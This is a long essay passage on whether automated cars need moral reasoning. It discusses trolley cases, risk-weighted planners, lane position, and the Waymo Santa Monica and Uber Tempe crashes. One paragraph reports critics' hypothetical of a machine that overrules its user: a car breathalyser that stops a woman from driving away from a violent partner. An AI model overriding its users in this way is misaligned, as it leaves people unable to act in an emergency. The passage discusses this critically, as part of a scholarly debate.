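The egalitarian rule also multiplies each harm by a measure of its distance from the average. Braking puts almost all the harm on one person, so the car swerves. If the average is across the people involved, equal harms score zero however severe they are. The car would then injure all three people badly and equally instead of injuring one of them slightly.

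The contractarian rule, based on Rawls, minimises the largest harm, as long as the harm to everyone else stays below a danger threshold. This alone would favour the swerve, because its largest harm is 30 rather than 54. But the rule also requires the car to obey the traffic code and not to endanger anyone who had no part in creating the dilemma. The oncoming driver had no part in it, so the car brakes.

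The 2023 chapter contains no simulations or road tests of these rules, so it offers no evidence that a car using them would drive more safely or that the public would accept the results. Evans and colleagues suggest choosing some standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and then finding weights that produce those results, which means somebody has to make the moral judgements before the weights are set.

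### Moral rules under another name

The theory does put explicit moral rules into the machine. "Minimise the weighted sum of expected harms" is a moral principle, and the software represents it and calculates with it. The theory's components are much the same as the Munich planner's, and Goodall could accept nearly all of the theory.

Unlike him, Evans and colleagues deny that the car understands or applies ethics. If valences and profiles are the designers' decisions, the public can ask who made them and demand changes. Evans and colleagues want people to keep reviewing these decisions as laws and attitudes change. They also say that programming a moral theory is easier than choosing one and justifying it to society. The cyclist example supports this claim, because each of the three rules takes only a few lines of code, but the car brakes under two of them and swerves under the other.

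The chapter gives good reasons to attribute moral reasoning to designers, but not to leave moral quantities out of the planner. "Automated driving without moral reasoning" would therefore be a more accurate title.

### The critique of artificial moral agents

A stricter version of the view would keep moral terms out of machines altogether. Its best-known statement is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). By their definition, an artificial moral agent's moral reasoning must go beyond safety. They reject each reason machine ethicists give for building such agents.

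Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. They are replying to the claim that moral machines are inevitable because robots increasingly work in places such as hospitals, where lives are at stake. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the AI system Corti checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts an operator, who makes the decision.

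Machines can prevent harm without being moral, so the need to prevent harm is not in itself a reason to build moral machines. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody calls either of them moral. Engineers who want safe robots should say so, because the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them.

Machine ethicists also argue that complex robots will meet situations their engineers can't foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would limit where such robots work. They note that AlphaGo's designers can't predict its next move, but this harms nobody because the program only plays Go. They add that it is inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and also promise that moral reasoning will make the public trust it. Limiting where machines work helps less with robotaxis, which already work in restricted areas full of pedestrians and cyclists.

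Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question some supporters' hope that a moral machine would refuse to let people misuse it, because a machine that overrules people has to recognise exceptions. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser won't let the engine start. They also doubt that robots would reason better than humans, since there is no agreed standard for judging them, and they warn that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Building these robots may not teach us much about human morality either, because emotion and circumstance influence people's judgements in ways that ethical theories leave out. They call for a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills.

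#### The replies

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), several machine ethicists each give their own reply. The philosopher Fabio Fossa points out that Corti only supports a person, so it is weak evidence about fully automated tasks. Driving arguably requires moral agency when a human does it, so automating the whole task also hands its moral side to the machine. He thinks society can ban automated cars, ignore the moral side of driving, or build cars that are sensitive to it, and he prefers the last option.

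In the same paper, the Andersons object that ethics means taking the best action, which isn't always the harmless one. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. They still want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. They say safety isn't enough when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with a value such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In an emergency, an automated car may face a conflict between two people's safety with no time to ask a human, so they conclude that the car must make the moral choice itself.

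They are right that safety alone can't settle a conflict between two people's safety. But the lack of time only rules out deciding during the emergency, and a designer can decide months earlier, as Lin pointed out. Alejandro Rosas argues in Poulsen and colleagues that future machines with general intelligence will need moral reasoning, but even he thinks that cars in trolley cases should probably just follow the law. He thinks such a car would be an implicit ethical agent and would only have to reason about the facts.

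Part of this dispute is about words. Formosa and Ryan count a car as a simple artificial moral agent if it swerves towards the smaller group of pedestrians because its program maximises happiness. Evans and colleagues would say the same car makes no moral decision. The proposed moratorium also depends on wording, because a company could avoid it by selling the Munich planner as "safe" instead of "ethical". The roboticist Alan Winfield, who agrees that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable, called the moratorium premature in 2019 because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed.

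### Moral entities but not moral agents

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), says that computers are moral entities, not just neutral tools, even though they aren't moral agents.

Johnson starts from a standard account of action with five conditions. An agent has an internal mental state, which includes an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the internal state causes the outward behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the recipient of that effect can be helped or harmed. A computer can meet the last four conditions. It fails the first because it has no intention to act, which Johnson thinks can only come from an agent's freedom. For example, two men might have the same beliefs and desires about a woman and both have a gun within reach, yet only one chooses to shoot.

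A computer still differs from a natural object because somebody designed it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She concludes that designer, artefact and user act together, and that all three should be open to moral evaluation. With a robotaxi, the passenger who chooses a destination and the company that puts the car on the road share the user's role.

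Johnson also considers a program that spreads a worm to vulnerable computers and learns better ways to break in. Its designer may no longer know how it works, but Johnson thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns as somebody programmed it to learn, and the designer took a risk in making it. The same reasoning would apply to a learned driving system, though in the dispute over the responsibility gap, people disagree about whether designers can fairly be held responsible for harms they couldn't foresee.

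Johnson goes too far when she says that computers can never be independent moral agents. She admits that human freedom is mysterious and that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it, which supports only uncertainty about future machines. For today's cars, she needs only the weaker claim that nobody has good reason to attribute intentions to a motion planner.

### The social contract of driving

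Designers who accept this responsibility still have to decide what the car should do. Chris Gerdes, who worked with Thornton on constraints and costs, thinks traffic law and the courts have already settled most of that question. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes driving as a social contract that has developed over more than a century. Its core is a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other road users.

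Gerdes worked out the details with colleagues at Ford in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which ranks three rules. The car must first maintain its duty of care to all road users, then actively avoid harm, and then follow the traffic code. It may break the code when necessary to avoid a collision, and US courts can accept that necessity as a defence. It may not speed just because human drivers do. If automated cars obey the code strictly, lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing the code.

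When someone creates a dilemma by breaching their duty of care, Gerdes wants the car to resolve the conflict with that person, without involving anyone else or comparing the injuries that different people might suffer. The car still owes that person a duty of care and must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them.

#### The cyclist who enters the lane

Gerdes applies this to a cyclist who suddenly enters the automated car's lane. The car should brake, and if there is no oncoming traffic, it can cross the double yellow line to avoid her. If another car is coming, the automated car must stay out of its way, even if that means hitting the cyclist. The result is the same as under the contractarian rule, but the software doesn't need to predict how badly anyone would be hurt.

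Other arguments also support this answer. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues on technical grounds that braking should be the default in a crash, rather than evasive action. In one of the best-known trolley cases, a bystander can turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. Hölzer notes that Thomson once thought this permissible but had changed her mind by 2008. Designers therefore can't rely on philosophers to agree that a car may endanger one innocent person to save several others.

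But suppose the oncoming car is further away, so that swerving carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it, while staying in the lane is certain to injure the cyclist. Most people would surely want the car to swerve. Gerdes's principle permits this only if so small a risk is compatible with the care owed to the oncoming driver. It probably is, since D'Amato and colleagues want the car to avoid only unreasonable risks. A 1 in 20 risk might not be, so the designer has to set a limit. It would be sensible to allow a larger risk to save the cyclist's life than to spare her a bruise, but then the designer is comparing harms, which Gerdes hoped to avoid.

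The principle is also less useful when the person who created the conflict isn't the one in danger. If the cyclist swerved because a parked driver opened a door in front of her, the car can't resolve the conflict with that driver. Gerdes also mentions collisions caused by mechanical failures and fallen trees, and when a tree falls, there may be no one who breached a duty of care.

D'Amato and colleagues call translating legal precedent into an algorithm "far from trivial", which is more accurate than the claim in their abstract that developers "simply" have to translate the principles into engineering requirements. They accept that converting words such as "reasonable" and "prudent" into specifications takes human judgement, and they want these decisions to meet the same standard of reasonableness as a driver's.

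*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines speeding and mounting the pavement as ways a car might break traffic rules to reduce risk. Gerdes's ranking would allow a car to drive onto an empty pavement to miss a cyclist, because it puts avoiding harm above obeying the traffic code. Evans and colleagues suggest banning cars from using the pavement in any situation. Both accounts leave the moral reasoning to people, but they differ on what the designer should make the car do.

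The social contract is clear when one person has plainly broken the rules and swerving would plainly endanger someone else. In closer cases, designers have to decide how much risk is reasonable, and the law more often provides a standard for defending that decision than a numerical limit.

### How the three positions compare

All three positions can accept that a car's conduct matters morally. The deepest disagreement about moral quantities is among those who think moral reasoning belongs to designers. Only some supporters of explicit rules think the machine has to reason.

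| Position | Does the car's conduct have moral content? | Must it calculate with moral quantities? | Must it reason morally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and control are enough | Yes, since a crash can injure people | No; distances, speeds and braking limits are enough | No |
| Moral rules belong in the machine | Yes | Yes | Disputed: Goodall says yes, but the Munich planner only applies a formula |
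| Moral reasoning belongs to designers | Yes, because of what it means for people | Disputed: Evans and colleagues use them, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask only for safe machines | No |

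## Whether automated cars choose between people's safety

All three positions assume that a car can put one person in danger to spare another. How often cars do this depends partly on physics and differs between emergencies and ordinary driving.

### Control in an emergency

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever face a real trolley case. In such a case, the car can't avoid a crash but can still control who gets hurt, and he thinks these two conditions rarely hold together. As Keeling summarises the argument, a car that is slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and at speeds where a dilemma might arise, it is unlikely to have enough control to distribute the harm. A breakdown is unlikely to create a dilemma either, because a fault bad enough to make a crash unavoidable would probably also disable the steering or the software. Slow crashes also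 tend to harm people unequally, which makes the decision easier than in a trolley case. For example, a pedestrian may die in a collision at a speed that would only bruise a passenger whose car hits a wall.

Himmelreich offers this as a worry, not a proof, because it depends on facts about cars. With the tyres and reaction time assumed earlier for stopping distances, a car travelling below about 38 km/h needs less room to stop than to move two metres sideways. He is right at those speeds, because a car that could steer round somebody could also stop. At 50 km/h, a car can't stop in time for somebody between about 13 and 17 metres ahead, but it can still steer round them. At 100 km/h, that range is about 27 to 61 metres. So on a fast road a car can have more than a second in which it can't stop but can still steer, if it uses all of its tyres' grip.

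That becomes a dilemma only if someone is also in the way on the second path and the car can detect this. So Himmelreich's argument doesn't rule out trolley-like cases, but it limits them to fairly fast roads with people on both sides.

Regulators can narrow these choices further. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, describes a United Nations regulation for cars that keep themselves in lane but can ask a human to take over. Such a car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, doesn't cause a collision with another road user in its predicted path, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer argues that the human makes little difference here, since a request to take over moments before a crash is useless. Even a car with perfect control may not hit a second person to save the first,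 so the regulation settles the dilemma in advance, in favour of the person who wasn't in the car's path.

### Why impossible cases might still matter

Keeling thinks there are plausible trolley cases on real roads, but he argues that even if there were none, it wouldn't follow that trolley cases are irrelevant to the moral design problem. He is responding to the argument that we can learn from trolley cases about dilemmas in which a car must harm somebody, but cars won't face such dilemmas, so trolley cases are irrelevant. That conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that an imagined case is relevant only if cars will face it on the road.

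Keeling shows what is wrong with that premise by applying it to physics. The ideal gas law says that

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of it, R a constant and T its absolute temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. There is no such gas, yet the law predicts well enough what happens when somebody heats a real one in a sealed tank. A trolley case is meant to do the same for morality. It removes the noise of a real street to show how one property of an act, such as whether it kills or merely lets die, affects whether the act is permissible.

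The comparison is useful but limited, because physicists can measure real gases and so know where the law breaks down, for example at very high pressure. We have no comparable way to measure moral verdicts. Keeling argues that if a property matters in a trolley case, we should assume it matters on real roads too, unless we have reason to think it matters in a radically different way there. That seems fair when someone uses a trolley case to refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough. It is less convincing when an engineer wants to know how much weight to give the property against speed, uncertainty and everything else the imagined case left out.

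#### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling wants to refute the claim by the researchers Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal of any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm. He takes this to mean that only harm matters. Suppose that a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcycle will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the crowd will be unharmed. A car that only minimised harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and that most of us would think that requiring it to kill the motorcyclist is too demanding.

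He explains this by the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Another explanation is the philosopher Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which he discusses later. Roughly, it can be permissible to kill someone in the same event that saves more people, as when a bystander diverts a trolley, but not to kill someone as a means of bringing about that event, as when somebody pushes a man off a bridge to block the trolley. Hitting the motorcyclist looks more like the second case, because the car would be using him and his motorcycle to shield the crowd.

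The word "demanding" is a weak point, though. We hesitate to demand terrible acts of people partly because a person has to live with them afterwards, and a car doesn't. If the motorcyclist has a claim not to be run down, that claim has to support the argument by itself. It probably can, since few people would want to ride a motorcycle among cars programmed to use riders as barriers.

The case also partly supports the engineers, because Keeling's preferred answer is to brake, which they would have done anyway. They would add that no planner could predict a deflected skid well enough to justify aiming the car at somebody. But they can't say that braking minimises harm here, because the case is set up so that it doesn't. If they still think braking is right, they hold a view about killing and letting die, even if they don't describe it that way.

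#### What risk changes

Another objection is that trolley cases assume known outcomes, while the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids call reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the expected-utility formula introduced earlier, which multiplies the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

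Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at a crossing and can either hold its speed or slow down. If it holds its speed and she steps out, the outcome has a value of −1,000. Slowing down has a value of −5, whatever she does. If the chance of her stepping out is 2 per cent, holding speed has an expected value of −20, so the car should slow down. If a better forecast puts the chance at 0.2 per cent, holding speed has an expected value of −2, so the car should hold its speed. The forecast changes the decision but not the values of −1,000 and −5. In a trolley case every probability is 0 or 1, so the decision depends only on values like these. Keeling concludes that trolley cases can help to settle what the utility function should measure, and that this question is the same with or without risk. He says there is no point in calculating expected utility before answering it.

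This works for anything with a finite value, but less well for the kind of duty that trolley cases are often used to defend. If killing is absolutely forbidden, its value would have to be minus infinity. Any action with the slightest chance of killing someone would then also score minus infinity, so the car could never drive. If killing instead has a very large finite negative value, the car can drive, but a small enough chance of killing someone becomes acceptable in exchange for a quicker trip. That may be sensible, since we all accept that trade when we drive. But it is no longer the duty that the surgeon in Foot's example had, and a trolley case can't show how to get from one to the other. So risk raises a separate moral question about when exposing someone to danger wrongs them.

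Some philosophers have used trolley cases as inputs to a "collision optimisation algorithm". Derek Leben proposed one that compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling himself accepts that a car can't work this way, because it may not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival, and because engineers now tend to train driving software instead of giving it such rules. He compares this to utilitarianism. A utilitarian can hold that good consequences make an act right without advising anybody to calculate them before every act. Similarly, philosophers and engineers are supposed to use trolley cases while designing the car, to work out which properties of an act matter, so on his account the cases are relevant even if no car ever recognises one.

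### How often dilemmas would occur

People still usually cite Chatham's remark that Google's cars had never had to choose between two victims as evidence that dilemmas are rare. The robotics entrepreneur Rodney Brooks went further and said that human drivers never face such questions, so cars won't either. Against both claims, Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites a calculation by Samuel Schwartz. By some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a dilemma arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year.

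The figure of one dilemma per 12 billion miles is only a supposition, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate. Companies haven't driven enough miles to settle it. If the supposed rate were right, the 220 million miles that Waymo reports would have had about a one-in-fifty chance of including a dilemma. Chatham had far fewer miles to go on. Under a statistical rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in n tries could still have a true rate as high as 3 in n. If Google's cars had driven three million miles without a dilemma, the rate could have been as high as one per million miles, which would mean 12 million a year if every car in the world were automated. Chatham's experience is consistent with both that rate and one per 12 billion miles.

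The number of such choices also depends on how they are defined. Keeling's strict definition requires the car to know what each action will lead to, and no choice on real roads meets it. Freewheeling uses a looser definition, which covers any choice between actions that all foreseeably lead to harm. The writer's father once faced one on an icy road in north-east England, where he ran over a rabbit rather than brake and risk a skid. Choices like that must be common, but most are easy. They become hard as the harm at stake rises from hitting a rabbit to hitting a pedestrian, and at some point they also become rare.

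Companies have a reason to prefer the low estimates. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Freewheeling quotes, points out that people will criticise manufacturers whether their cars would kill passengers to save others or put passengers first. Companies can avoid both complaints by saying that the question never arises. This doesn't make the low estimates wrong, and even 1,000 dilemmas a year would be few beside the world's more than a million road deaths, so the engineers' priorities would still be right. Himmelreich sets trolley cases aside mainly because he thinks ordinary driving is harder. He doesn't rely on their rarity, since rare events are certain to happen eventually and the car has to do something when they do.

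### Speed near a crossing

Himmelreich, a philosopher working with engineers at Stanford, had thought that how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing was an easy question, and he was surprised that lab meetings kept returning to it. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, he points out that a car can be sure of missing a child who runs out at the last second only if it drives at walking pace, which is too slow for a transport system. The earlier example of the parked van illustrates the same point.

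A company that runs automated cars chooses a speed for all of them, whereas a human driver chooses by feel and for one car. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy." A car covers the last 100 metres before a crossing in 9 seconds at 40 km/h and 12 seconds at 30 km/h. No passenger would miss the extra three seconds, but if a fleet passes such crossings 100 million times a year, the lower speed adds some 83,000 hours to its passengers' journeys, and the higher speed injures some pedestrians who would otherwise have been unhurt. The company's choice of speed determines both the delay and the number of injuries, even if the company never calculates either.

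The choice in Himmelreich's example is mostly between a pedestrian's safety and the passengers' time, not between her safety and someone else's. An engineer could accept the whole example and still say that the car never chooses whom to harm.

Deciding whom to stop for is closer to choosing between people. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, Oregon, which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. None of the drivers faced a dilemma, and probably few noticed what they were doing. An automated car that copied them would create the same unequal danger and delay. The law can have a similar effect. US courts base damages partly on the income lost by a victim's dependants, so a company that programmed its cars to keep expected damages the same everywhere would have them drive more carefully in rich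 neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The people whose safety differs live in different streets, which is one reason nobody would call this a trolley case.

### Position in the lane

The clearest everyday choice between people is how far left or right a car should drive. Geisslinger's example was an automated car with a truck on one side and a cyclist on the other. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) used this kind of situation to turn the trolley case into a statistical one. On any single trip, the car will almost certainly pass both safely. But over enough trips there will be crashes, and the position the company chose affects how many of the injured are cyclists and how many are passengers.

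Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet makes 100 million such passes. Waymo, at 500,000 paid rides a week, would make that many in a year if each ride included about four.

| Position in the lane | Cyclists badly hurt | Passengers badly hurt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm nearer the cyclist | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Middle | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 cm nearer the truck | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 60 cm nearer the truck | 5 | 29 | 34 |

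In every row, a given pass has less than a one in two million chance of injuring anyone, so no engineer watching the car would see a dilemma. Yet moving the car from the middle to 30 centimetres nearer the truck spares ten cyclists and injures seven passengers who would have been safe. A company that cared only about the total number of injuries would make the move, because it lowers that total. A company that put its customers first would drive nearer the cyclist, as Geisslinger warned, and its crash record might still look excellent compared with a human driver's.

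Himmelreich's doubt about control doesn't apply here, because the car isn't skidding or out of time and can hold its position to within a few centimetres for as long as necessary. Uncertainty doesn't prevent the car from choosing either, because the choice is already between risks.

The bull bar in the title is a rigid metal frame on the front of a car. It protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, which is why the European Union regulates such bars. Nobody who fits one has decided to injure a particular person. Regulators acted because of the bars' combined effect on pedestrians, and they didn't have to solve the trolley problem first. They could treat lane position in the same way, although a habit of driving 30 centimetres too far to the right is harder to detect than a bull bar. Detecting it would take years of crash data or access to the software.

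One real objection to calling this a choice between people is that the car's position in its lane only slightly changes each person's share of a tiny risk. Everyone will probably be fine, whereas in a trolley case somebody will die and the driver decides who. Most of us accept such small risks from others every day in return for being allowed to impose them. These are good reasons not to describe the company as sacrificing cyclists. But the car's position still isn't morally neutral, since a cyclist who never uses a robotaxi gets little in return for a closer pass.

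People seem to recognise that an automated car's position in its lane affects whose safety is at risk. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a survey in which participants decided how much room an automated car should leave to the vehicles on its left and right. The middle of the lane gave the lowest total risk of an accident, and participants chose it when both vehicles carried the same number of people. When the numbers differed, they moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer passengers, accepting a higher chance of an accident to keep it away from the larger group.

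The result is useful because the larger surveys have become harder to interpret. The Moral Machine found a preference for saving more people, which seemed to persist when Bigman and Gray let participants choose equal treatment. A recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent preferred equality. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and thinks the two figures are swapped. If so, the preference for saving more people largely disappears once people can decline to choose. Participants in the lane survey could also have declined, by leaving the car in the middle, but they chose a side when the numbers were unequal.

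### Whose risk the planner counts

Tolksdorf and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology test the effect of changing only the planner's concern for other people. They object that most planners that consider risk, including the Munich planner, estimate it from the car's point of view. Two parties to the same possible collision can face different risks, because one is usually hurt worse and one may know less about what the other will do. For example, a driver being overtaken through her blind spot can't see the car about to cut in front of her, although its sensors have a clear view of her.

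The researchers define risk as the expected severity of a collision and gave their planner three ways of counting it. The egoistic cost adds up the risk that other road users pose to the automated car. The altruistic cost adds up the risk that the car poses to them. The collective cost is the average of the two:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

Since the other two costs are scaled in the same way, a unit of risk adds the same amount to the collective cost whoever bears it. In effect the planner minimises total risk, with no term for how evenly that risk is shared. In each case it also tries to keep to its route and target speed.

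The researchers ran 683 scenarios from the CommonRoad collection: 547 at a T-junction, 71 in which lanes merge, and 65 recorded on a US motorway. The planner also requires a value for how uncertain other drivers are about what the car will do, and the researchers tried low, moderate and high values. They ran each scenario seven times, with one egoistic run and three runs of each of the other two types.

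The choice of cost function changed how the car drove. In one of the T-junction scenarios, the car had to turn left across traffic. With the egoistic cost function, it turned before another vehicle reached the junction, but with either of the others it stopped and let the vehicle through. In a merging scenario with the collective cost function, the car sped up and took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but dropped back and took a wider gap when they were less certain.

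Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. It barely slowed the car, which covered about 52 metres on average at the T-junction under either setting. Pure altruism did worst overall, because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making other people safer than the collective cost did.

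Changing one term in the planner can make the same car, with the same sensors and in the same traffic, safer for its passengers or safer for everyone else. This seems inconsistent with the idea that a planner that only avoids collisions is neutral between people. Designers who include only the car's own risk are also deciding how much other people's risk matters, because they give it no weight.

The percentages deserve less confidence. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and only the 65 motorway scenarios came from recorded traffic. Like the Munich team, they judged success by the same risk measures that the planner was minimising. Their measure of risk to other people also includes those people's uncertainty about the car. A fall of 22 per cent therefore doesn't mean 22 per cent fewer injuries, since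 some of it may come from lower uncertainty. Predictable driving does prevent crashes on real roads, because it gives people a chance to get out of the way, but the simulation couldn't measure that benefit because the other vehicles never reacted.

Pedestrians and cyclists have the most to gain from such a planner, but none of the three kinds of scenario provides much information about them either. The researchers also simplified the estimate of how badly each party would be hurt, and they expect a better estimate to increase the differences between people's risks.

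### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries.

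The car had no second victim to consider and no reason to swerve. It braked hard, as Chatham recommends. Waymo said that, by its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is accurate, the car's faster reaction made the impact far milder, as the engineers' case predicts.

But that comparison begins when the child appears. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children around it. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about five metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and from 16 mph it would have stopped within that distance. A human driver who had seen the children and slowed to 10 mph, then took a full second to react, would have hit the child at about 7 mph, not much faster than the car did. Caution before the emergency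 can therefore make up for nearly all of a machine's advantage in reaction time. A machine that reacted as quickly as the car but was travelling at 10 mph would have stopped more than two metres short of the child.

That doesn't mean 16 mph was the right speed. If the child had appeared four metres ahead instead of five, the car would have had to be going 14 mph or less, and at three metres, 12 mph or less. However, the car could have taken into account that it was outside a school at drop-off time, when a parked vehicle is much more likely to have a child behind it than on an ordinary street.

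Driving the last 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 would have taken about nine seconds longer. It is hard to see what could justify refusing that delay outside a school for half an hour each morning. The same limit beside every parked car in the city would be harder to justify. Between these two cases, a company has to decide how much to delay other people on each street to keep a child safer.

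## Whether perception, training and control settings contain value judgments

A company that decides how fast its cars may drive past a school is obviously trading delay against safety. Its engineers make the same trade less visibly when they decide how sure the software must be that a shape is a person before the car brakes. If ethics adds nothing to perception and control, the facts alone should settle that threshold. A setting contains a value judgment if two engineers could agree on every fact and still disagree about the setting because one cares more about some outcome than the other does.

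### The braking threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a shape ahead is a pedestrian whom the car will hit unless it brakes. It can make two mistakes. A needless stop costs C_false, which covers the delay, the discomfort and the chance that the car behind runs into it. A missed pedestrian costs C_miss. If the car drives on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, assuming that braking prevents the collision and that a necessary stop costs nothing. The car should therefore brake when

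(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is the expected-utility sum that Keeling uses for a pedestrian who may step out, with costs in place of utilities.

If engineers count a missed pedestrian as being as bad as 100 needless stops, the car should brake when the chance that a shape is a person exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If they count a miss as being as bad as 1,000 needless stops, the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A car with the second setting brakes for a shape that has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a person, and a car with the first drives on. On average, one in 200 such shapes is a person, so the more cautious car makes 199 needless stops for every person it brakes for. Sensor data can be used to estimate the 0.5 per cent chance, but not to determine whether 199 needless stops are too many. The two mistakes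 also affect different people, since needless stops affect passengers and the drivers behind, while a miss harms someone outside the car.

A real car updates p many times a second, and p usually rises as a pedestrian gets closer. The threshold therefore mostly affects how early the car brakes. That still matters, because in the earlier example of the parked van, braking a third of a second later meant an impact at 29 km/h instead of none.

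An engineer could try to make the choice factual by looking for the threshold that leaves the fewest people hurt, since needless hard braking causes some rear-end crashes and failing to detect pedestrians causes some deaths. That would narrow the disagreement considerably, but somebody would still have to decide how many cases of whiplash are as bad as one death, and whether lost time counts. Better sensors help more. If the software is nearly always certain, it gives few shapes a probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and it hardly matters which threshold the company picked. But software isn't always certain, as two well-documented crashes show.

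### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's own driving software, with a human operator on board to take over in an emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and prosecutors later charged her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

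| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
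| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to expect it, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

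Most of this was a failure of perception and prediction that better perception would have fixed. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed. According to the company, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But the software in use that night also needed a rule for what to do when it detected an emergency late, and Uber's rule is harder to describe as a perception problem.

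When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit, the software held off braking for one second. Uber told the investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded to alert her. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision completely. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. In Tempe the emergency began 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

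When braking can only soften a collision, C_miss in the threshold formula has to be replaced by the harm that braking would still prevent. Uber's rule gave that benefit a weight of zero, which makes the threshold C_false / C_false, or 100 per cent, so the car would not brake however certain it was. Yet braking could still have reduced the harm. The car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency. Ignoring delays in the brakes, immediate braking at Uber's maximum would have cut the impact speed to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the looser limit on abruptness that Uber adopted afterwards.

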